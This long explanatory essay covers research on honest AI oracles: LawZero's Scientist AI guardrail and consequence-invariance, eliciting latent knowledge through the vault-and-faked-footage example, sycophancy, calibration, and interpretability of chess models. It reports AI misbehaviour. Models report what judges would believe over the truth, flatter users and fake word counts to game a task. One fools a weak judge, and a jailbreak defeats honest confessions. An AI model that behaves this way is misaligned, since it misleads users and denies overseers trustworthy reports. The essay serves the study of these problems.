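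LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55% probability that they would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. Suppose the chance of harm without the answer is 1%, a figure added here for illustration. The log-odds of harm then rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. If the threshold is 1, this increase exceeds it and the user gets no prediction.

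This selects answers by their effects, which training must avoid. Bengio and colleagues accept it at this stage because the criterion is explicit and comes from people, whereas a preference that formed during training might be invisible. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option. It would not be cautious when, for example, a doctor needs a forecast in an emergency, and they leave such cases for separate analysis.

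A threshold for single answers may not be enough either. Suppose that each of a thousand answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up. Every answer would pass easily, yet together they would raise a 1% chance of harm to more than 99%. The safety argument therefore also needs the assumption that, even with a perfect predictor, the whole series of released answers does not raise the log-odds of harm by more than a limit called A_safe. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this for each harmful event and each way of using the system.

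### Relabelling the future

A vague rule against rewarding consequences could miss a hidden preference, so Bengio and colleagues define what they call consequence-invariance by swapping futures that are indistinguishable under the prior.

Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide between two outcomes, A and B, and nothing in the past favours either. Swapping the labels A and B everywhere would not affect a training procedure that rewards only accuracy. But if a procedure gives a bonus to predictors whose answers make A more likely, the swap would redirect the bonus to predictors that make B more likely, revealing that the procedure favours one outcome over the other.

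In general, a relabelling σ matches every possible world with another one. It must leave the past unchanged and preserve all prior probabilities. If σQ is the predictor that answers each relabelled question as Q would answer the original one, or the reverse, the conditions are:

- For a predictor, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).
- For a training loss J, J(Q) = J(σQ).
- For a training process, the chance of moving from Q to some new predictor equals the chance of moving from σQ to the relabelled version of that new predictor.

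These must hold for every permitted σ. The Bayesian posterior meets the condition for predictors. P_n(σy | σx) is the prior probability of σy, σx and the data together, divided by that of σx and the data. The relabelling preserves prior probabilities and does not affect the data, which lie in the past, so the numerator and denominator are the same as for y and x. A predictor that gave every statement the same probability would also meet the condition, so consequence-invariance does not guarantee accuracy.

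Bengio and colleagues require the loss and the training process to meet this condition, so that nothing pushes a predictor's errors in a preferred direction. They do not require it of every predictor that appears during training, since a randomly initialised network makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly fail. They concede that even the requirement on training is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that the exact link between the formal condition and the rule in words still needs work. The condition rules nothing out when the past already determines the outcome, because no relabelling can then change it.

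### The random walk

They illustrate the condition with a counter that moves one step left or right on a line of whole numbers each round. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability of a move to the right, and the announcement influences the move. Any announced probability between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true one. (The formula in the paper has an inequality the wrong way round, which would make the true probability one minus the announced one. The surrounding text needs the version described here, and the symmetry holds in both.)

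Every announcement in this range is accurate, so requiring accuracy cannot stop the predictor from steering. To bring the counter to +3, for example, it could announce 3/4 whenever the counter is below 3 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The counter would drift towards 3 by half a step per round on average and then stay close to it, and the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

Now swap left and right in the future. If the prior treats the two directions alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

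Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z)

The condition requires the AI to announce 1/2 at zero, and its announcements at +1 and −1 to add up to 1. This rules out the strategy for reaching +3, which announces 3/4 at both positions, for a total of 1.5. Any pull towards +3 on one side of zero must come with an equal pull towards −3 on the other.

But a predictor can satisfy the equation everywhere and still steer the counter towards zero, by announcing 3/4 when the counter is left of zero, 1/4 when it is right of zero and 1/2 when it is at zero. Bengio and colleagues admit that a target which the symmetry leaves in place has no protection. The equation also permits the opposite strategy, which announces 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right and so drives the counter ever further from zero. If being far from zero on either side were harmful, consequence-invariance would not prevent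 that harm.

Symmetry may fail to rule out a bias towards some real dangers. If two countries were interchangeable under the prior, this symmetry would rule out a bias towards a war started by one in particular. It would not rule out a bias towards war between them, because "There is a war between them" means the same thing when the countries are swapped.

More symmetries give more protection. In another version of the example, the positions form a circle, and a random shift after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. Each position is then interchangeable with every other, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer towards any one of them. Protection in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. The result for the walk also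 assumes a prior that treats all possible announcements as equally likely.

### The safety bound

With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, and its released answers would then be as safe as those of an ideal predictor with the same guardrail. Actual training stops earlier, so Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance that an imperfectly trained predictor is dangerous, meaning that its answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe despite the guardrail. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in cases where accurate estimates would trigger the guardrail.

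They sort predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that those in one band have roughly the same total error. The bound is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, some share of randomly initialised predictors is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band.

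The following numbers are invented:

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | none |
| Medium | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 million | 20 times |
| Low | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 million | 50 times |

R_shell is 1 in 10 million and C_bad is 50, so the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 200,000. The true chance would be lower, at most 1 in 5 million, because the bound combines the worst share from one band with the worst increase from another.

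The short proof limits the dangerous share in each band and then averages over the bands. It would work for any training method with a suitable C_bad, including reinforcement learning. Consequence-invariance is only a reason here to expect C_bad to be small. If training made half of the predictors in the low band dangerous, C_bad would be 500 million and the bound would be 50, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. The safety argument therefore depends on the size of the two terms.

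Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. A dangerous predictor would have to let the chatbot's reply through at all 10,000 moments. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

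They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But independence matters a great deal, because a single flaw, such as a general tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, the share would be 1%.

An appendix replaces independence with a geometric assumption. Suppose a predictor's error has a fixed total size and points in a random direction in a space with a million dimensions, roughly one for each question. If 10,000 of the dimensions concern safety, they contain 1% of the squared error on average. The chance that they contain 2% or more is below 10^−849, according to the appendix's formula. This result depends on the error pointing in a random direction, which errors in neural networks need not do. Bengio and colleagues note that the advantage could collapse if the dangerous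 errors lie in directions that barely change the loss, where predictors can differ widely.

They argue that C_bad is small because training has no signal for which predictors would cause harm. Training does respond to other features, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss, and some of these might correlate with danger. To check this, they propose taking predictors with similar losses and testing whether these features predict which ones behave dangerously. A strong correlation would suggest that C_bad is large. The argument also covers goals that nobody rewarded, because the bound counts dangerous predictors regardless of what made them dangerous.

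Bengio and colleagues say that neither term can be computed directly in practice, and they report no measurement of either. Testers could refute a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would not confirm the estimate. Estimating the dangerous share would be especially hard in the low-loss bands, which matter most for a finished product, because a randomly initialised network almost never lands in one.

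### What the proposal leaves open

Bengio and colleagues are explicit about the limits of their argument. They do not claim to establish any of the following:

- People cannot misuse an honest predictor.
- The predictor avoids harmful mistakes that come simply from too little data or computing power.
- The data contain enough information for even an ideal reasoner to recognise every hazard.
- Nobody has rigged the prior or the data to steer the answers.
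- The system resists users who craft questions to defeat its safeguards.
- Agents that use the predictor as a component are safe, or several predictors remain safe when they interact.
- The predictor reveals everything it represents internally.

They also specify what the conversion of text into facts and claims must achieve without giving a complete method for it.

One objection is that this conversion requires taking a position on disputed questions, such as whether moral statements can be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong". This avoids the philosophical dispute, but it does not ensure that the predictor will reach correct moral views. According to LawZero, training does not produce a flatterer or a schemer, but it does not produce a saint either. Developers still have to decide which events count as harmful. Bengio and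 colleagues think a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They hope an imperfect one will be enough here, because only the guardrail uses it and training never optimizes against it.

A more practical doubt is whether the factual form will keep its meaning in fields such as politics or history, where nearly every record would be a claim rather than an established fact. The predictor might then learn to treat "X is true" as "people generally say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many claims from different sources, which should make it more useful to the predictor than a separate account of each claim. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor answers consistently across paraphrases and translations. The reply seems weakest where many sources share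 the same mistake, because a common belief would then explain their claims as well as a fact would.

Competition from agents is another problem. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Scaffold can search databases, run programs and pass the results to the predictor, so the whole system can be active even though the predictor is not. But they cannot let the predictor learn from the effects of its own actions without giving up the safety argument, and Gwern expected such learning to be one of agents' main advantages.

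Users could also turn the predictor into an adviser for almost any goal by asking what an expert with that goal would do. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and none about how agents behave. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude forecasts of elections, markets and wars, which are among the forecasts people would most want from an oracle. A looser rule would need a filter to distinguish harmless questions about what people will do from requests for a plan.

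Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Bengio and colleagues also see a use for experiments that further train an existing language model on converted data with the new objective. Such a model would lack the clean start their safety argument requires, but comparing it with ordinary models could show whether the method makes answers more accurate and safer.

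## Whether a model that knows something will also say it

Gurkenglas thought that an oracle needs something extra in training before it will report what it knows. Base models are a good test of this because developers have trained them only to predict text, which gives them no incentive to hide or volunteer facts. *Article review: Discovering latent knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)*, a post on LessWrong, points out that such a model will deny something it knows whenever a denial is the more likely text. An extreme example would be a model stating in Danish that it does not speak Danish.

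The obvious remedy is to reward good answers. But somebody has to judge which answers are good, and the judges may not know.

### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this worry into a research problem. A model may build up information because it improves the model's predictions, even if that information never appears in its output. In a talk that Gerlach announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano gave the example of a model trained on video, which may work out where objects are and how fast they are moving in order to predict what comes next.

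Christiano and his co-authors imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model may well represent the tampering, since it has to predict the resulting footage, but people can't see the tampering in that footage. They would have to ask the model, so its developers might train it to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct.

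The usual illustration is a diamond in a vault. Someone asks the model whether the diamond is still there:

| What happened | What the camera shows | True answer | Answer people would believe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with a faked recording | Diamond | No | Yes |

Suppose training contains ten thousand cases like the first two. A model that reports the truth and one that reports what its judges would believe give the same answers and earn the same reward, so nobody can tell them apart from those answers. Their answers differ only when the recording is fake. If such a case gets into training unnoticed, the judges will reward the wrong answer.

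A model can report what people would believe instead of what it knows, even if it has no goals of its own and no wish to deceive anyone. The result depends on which habit is easier to learn, and neither is obviously simpler. To report the truth, the model has to translate its own representation of the vault into words, while reporting what people would believe requires a good model of people, which a model trained on human text already has.

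### Scientist AI's partial answer

Bengio and colleagues respond by removing human judgement from the reward. Because their predictor distinguishes facts from claims, people can ask separately whether the diamond is in the vault and whether a guard would say so. The statements the Explainer proposes are also used to make the final prediction, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should increase the loss.

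Bengio and colleagues admit that this does not fully solve the problem. A network may represent things that never appear in its verbal output. It might even contain a search process that produces coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They fall back on their safety bound, which does not require a full solution.

But the bound covers only harm, and a predictor that merely fails to mention a useful fact is not dangerous by the paper's definition. Even if the bound is sound, it doesn't show that the oracle will be informative.

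### How much a base model can already do

Existing models offer some evidence on how much reward an oracle needs. Base models often give useless answers to a question asked on its own. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested base models on three tasks: recognising correct solutions to school maths problems, recognising true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Even with a carefully refined prompt, accuracy was often no better than guessing. The models do much better when the prompt includes solved examples, which do not change the parameters. So the models already had the information, but the question alone did not make clear what sort of text should follow.

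Wen and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Lin and colleagues that base models and their post-trained versions choose nearly the same words. Most of the differences are in style, such as the phrases that link sentences.

Changing how a program draws answers from a model can also improve them. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), Karan and Du matched the results of supervised fine-tuning (further training on correct answers) by using Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which repeatedly proposes changes to an answer and tends to keep those to which the model assigns high probability.

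*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. It examines whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. In this kind of training, a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The paper measures ability with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

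An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 128 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has about a 92% chance of solving the second, so it averages 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

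Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

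A base model could reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. The trained model had valid reasoning for 23 of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

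These results suggest that the reward taught the models little new but still made them much better oracles. Someone who asks a question usually reads one answer and can't check 256. If the right answer comes up once in 50 attempts, the model can in some sense answer the question, but the user will nearly always get a wrong answer.

These results may not generalise far. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, the study is now about a year and a half old, and Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained for much longer would eventually surpass the base model. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, does extend what it can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training problems follow a suitable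 curriculum. Yue and colleagues' experiments also concern reasoning towards an answer, which differs somewhat from stating a fact the model already represents.

### Getting answers without human labels

Wen and colleagues went further and tried to turn a base model into a good judge without telling it a single correct answer. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model itself. It scores a set of labels as

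U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log-probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled true. α sets the balance between P and I.

The search starts with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random. At each step, the program picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape a bad start, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

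The results were close to those from correct labels:

| Task | Model's own labels | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The method scored 68.0% at choosing the better of two replies, compared with 65.5% for ordinary human labels. The researchers were suspicious of results this good, so they repeated the experiments after removing the answers from the files, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model.

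The gender task is the most relevant to the vault. The model had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so a model that gave the answers people would believe should have scored about the same. It scored almost 80%, so in at least one case a model gave answers that its human judges could not have supplied. But the task is easy in a sense, because pretraining text contains plenty of writing by people who mention their gender.

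Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The model did no better than chance. The method finds concepts that already stand out to the model, so it can't discover what a particular person wants.

This limitation also applies to truth. "True" is a coherent way to label statements, but so is "what an educated person would say", and the two labels agree on most questions that anyone can check. Examples in a prompt have the same weakness if people chose them from cases they understood. Removing the reward therefore leaves the ambiguity in the vault example, although it avoids rewarding the wrong answer when judges are fooled.

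The method also involves human guidance, because the base model has already learned from human text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* therefore describes such procedures as semi-supervised if one counts the whole of training. It argues that they work when the base model's starting assumptions closely approximate the process that produced the data.

In their largest test, Wen and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on maths and programming. These scores are evidence that it gave answers that another reward model rated highly, since that model did the scoring. The assistant was still trained with a reward, but people did not have to supply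 the judgements behind it.

### Why grading rewards guessing

A model may be able to learn much of what it knows without a reward, but a reward can still change what it does when it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

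Part of the problem comes from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that generating correct statements is in a sense harder than recognising them, because a model that generates well can also serve as a classifier. Under their assumptions, and leaving out small terms,

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when telling valid from invalid

A model with no information about someone's birthday can do no better than a coin toss at telling the real date from a random one. Its error rate on that task is 1/2, so the formula puts its error rate when generating dates near 1. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

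A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict its training text badly, because people who write about a birthday usually know the date. The base model learns to write like them, so it gives a date even when it doesn't know the right one. Its probabilities can accurately reflect this uncertainty, spread over all 365 days, but the one date that a reader sees is almost certainly false.

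Post-training ought to fix this, and Kalai and colleagues agree that it has reduced some kinds of error, such as conspiracy theories. They blame the remaining errors largely on how developers grade models. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while wrong answers and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly then averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model should abstain.

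In general, if developers want an answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t, a suitable penalty is

t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a single model could be cautious or bold as required.

In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, and none of those nine gave credit for admitting uncertainty. Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers choose their training methods partly for the benchmark scores they produce. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same right-or-wrong grade directly as a training signal.

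If a model samples its answers at random, its expected reward under this grade is the probability it assigns to the right answer, which is the improper score without the logarithm. A model that assigns one answer a 70% chance of being right therefore does best by always giving that answer, and its output no longer shows the 30% chance that it is wrong.

### Agreeing with the user

Human approval adds another distortion. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises research showing that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, and lists this as one of the reasons trained models state falsehoods. Raters also often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit this bias.

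A sycophantic model tells users what they already think. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) links sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback and notes that sycophantic models adjust their confidence to suit the user's beliefs. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) similarly reports that models can become overly agreeable when the preference signal is too strong.

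Sycophancy is an everyday version of the vault problem. An evaluator with a mistaken belief rewards answers that repeat the mistake, and the model learns to give them. The evidence for this bias in human ratings seems solid, but the papers from 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on an older study by Sharma and colleagues, so they provide less evidence about how often the newest models flatter people.

### What post-training does to calibration

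A model is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its confidence suggests. Researchers usually measure this by grouping answers by confidence, then averaging the gaps between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. If a model's confidence is 90% for every answer and 60% of its answers are correct, its calibration error is 0.3.

Base models generally do well on this measure when researchers infer a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to words. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) and *BaseCal* (2026) cite several studies with similar results. *BaseCal* also uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of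 its post-trained version.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was clearly overconfident before this training, and the reward made it more so.

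Post-training does not always have this effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took models already trained with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them on their own correct answers. This reduced the calibration error to 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a version given more reinforcement learning. The theory of proper scoring rules would predict this result, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining.

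The point at which researchers measure confidence also matters. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated before they reasoned about a question. After reasoning, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of models trained in other ways. A model can be too confident overall and still be more confident when it is right, which helps anyone choosing among several of its answers.

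Readers of an oracle's answers usually see only words, not probabilities. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) counted how often models expressed doubt when nobody had asked about their confidence. They hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging is a weak signal of error. When a question left out something essential, such as which person it was about, the models mentioned the gap or stated their assumption in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

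### Adding calibration to the reward

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, developers could reward accurate confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier score. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If the model has only a 20% chance of being right and says so, it loses just 0.04 for a wrong answer.

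The Brier score gives a model no incentive to deliberately choose bad answers so that it can be certain they are wrong. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

A model rewarded for correctness plus a logarithmic score on its stated confidence might earn more by giving a wrong answer than by giving its best one. If its best answer has a 20% chance of being right and it reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is 0.2 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.50, or −0.30. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports zero confidence, it receives 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule with a limited penalty, whereas pretraining works well with an unlimited one.

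The researchers tested the method on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Training with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. These figures are consistent with a model that nearly always claims to be certain, since 100% confidence is 37 points higher than 63% accuracy. The combined reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03, with 62.1% accuracy.

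On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the base model. So what the model learned about uncertainty with the combined reward carried over to new questions, although a gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

On the questions about paragraphs, the base model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.53, worse than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Low accuracy explains part of this, but a base model can evidently have sensible probabilities for words and still state a confidence that means very little. Getting an oracle to say how sure it is seems to require some training for that purpose.

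Ma and colleagues found that, in their tests, the combined reward improved calibration but noticeably reduced accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. They argue that, for an overconfident model, the update that increases accuracy conflicts with the update that improves calibration. This need not contradict Damani and colleagues, who proved which answers earn the most reward, because a training run may never reach the point where the model gives those answers.

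Their solution is to reward the two parts of the output separately. The reward for a correct answer changes only how the model reasons and answers, and the reward for calibration changes only how it states its confidence. To reduce noise, they also compare the stated confidence with the share of correct answers in a group of attempts at the same question. If two out of eight attempts are right, the stated confidence should be about 0.25. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and reduced the calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

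These methods all require someone or something to know the right answer during training. They can teach a model to express doubt about maths problems and facts that people can look up. The tests don't show whether the model would also express doubt about a vault with a faked recording.

### Rewarding honest reports

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately. After GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, OpenAI sends it another message asking for a "confession". The model must list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed them, and mention anything it was unsure about. A second reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to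 an anonymous tip line.

In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It couldn't easily count the words, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In the confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported must be higher. For instance, if the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to report more than a fifth of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

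A second experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. As training went on, the main answers scored higher with the weak judge and lower with a stronger one. The weak judge also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly every failure. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is generally easier than inventing a consistent story.

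This is relevant to the vault, where the outcome also depends on which kind of report is easier to produce. But a confession is about what the model has just done, and the judge can often see the evidence in the conversation. The judge of the vault sees only the faked recording, so a false report there would not need an elaborate story.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. abhishuoza repeated the main experiment with a model of around eight billion parameters and found that training also made its confessions more honest. The confessions stayed honest when instructions pressured the model to be dishonest, except under an explicit jailbreak. They also depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work, so this kind of training can't make a model report mistakes it can't recognise.

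### An experiment on fictional vaults

To settle whether an oracle needs a reward, researchers would have to know what a model knows without relying on its answers. They could arrange this by planting the knowledge. Suppose they continue the pretraining of a base model on records of several thousand fictional vaults, each with a description of the camera footage and a log from a scale under the diamond. In some vaults, a thief has faked the footage but not the log. If the model predicts the logs accurately for new vaults of this kind, it has the information it needs to detect the theft. (Reading activations could provide a second check, since *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that this usually recovers what a model knows even when its answers are wrong.)

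The researchers would then make four copies of the model. They would give the first only a few solved examples in its prompt and fine-tune the second on its own coherent labels. They would train the third on the approval of judges who see only the footage, and the fourth with a reward for correct answers and calibrated confidence. All the examples and rewards would come from vaults with genuine footage, so they would fit both the truth and what people would believe. Finally, the researchers would ask every copy about vaults with fake footage.

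If the first two copies report the hidden thefts about as often as the fourth, prediction and a little prompting are enough, and Gurkenglas was wrong about the extra incentive. If only the fourth reports them, he was right, at least for models like these. If all four report that the diamond is safe, the reward is not the main problem, and people would need another way to extract the knowledge. Comparing the second and third copies would show how much harm human approval itself does.

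The experiment is worth repeating with models of several sizes. Larger models should be better at reading the logs, but also at predicting what a judge would believe, and nobody knows which improvement would influence their answers more.

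## Whether people can read useful knowledge out of a model

If all four copies in that experiment reported that the diamond was safe, people would have to look inside the model for signs of the theft. A microscope doesn't have to be rewarded for good answers, but it is useful only if such searches succeed. In 2019 Olah expected them to succeed, at least until models became much more capable than people.

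evhub described his forecast as a curve. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for instance, each coefficient shows how much one input adds to the result. Larger models are messier, and Olah suspected that they lacked the capacity to represent the concepts they needed and relied on confused substitutes. Still more capable models should then become clearer again. Olah had seen this in image classifiers, where InceptionV1 had clearer concepts than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue up to about human level, after which models would use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

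A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human player, would fall on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate without examining it. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lacked, but hoped that people could understand them with effort.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a much gloomier forecast, which it attributes to Yudkowsky. On this view, AI systems' concepts keep getting more alien as the systems become more powerful. Interpretability yields at best weak correlations that won't generalise well, partly but not only because its methods are primitive. Both forecasts include trouble with very powerful systems, so they differ mainly on how much people can read out of models before then.

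### Human concepts in a chess program

A probe is the simplest way to check whether a model has a particular human concept. To find out whether a chess network represents which side has more material, researchers can take four steps:

1. Collect chess positions and work out the material balance in each.
2. Run the network on them and record the activations h in one layer.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b comes as close as possible to the right balance.
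4. Test the formula on new positions.

If the formula still works, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied this method to a DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers reasoned that if probes could easily find human concepts, closer study should reveal more, and that otherwise the network would probably remain opaque. The probes recovered many human concepts accurately, although nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded playing like a person. Its knowledge of openings also developed rapidly at about the same time as many of these concepts became detectable. This is good evidence for Olah's side, because AlphaZero plays far better than any person and still shares many concepts with human players.

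In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. They describe these layers as drifting towards alien representations.

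Their result is only indirect evidence about the curve, because it compares layers of one model, while Olah compared models of different ability. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information they no longer need. Something similar seems to have happened in Olah's translation network, where the first word dominated the map of whole sentences.

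Probes show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. They can also only find concepts that somebody has already labelled, so to learn something new from a model, people need a method that does not start from their own list of concepts.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best-documented attempt is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025). They aimed to find chess concepts in AlphaZero that people lack, then teach them to some of the world's best players.

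AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues used both parts:

1. They selected positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late.
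2. For each position, they recorded the network's activations along the line of play AlphaZero chose and along weaker lines that the search had considered.
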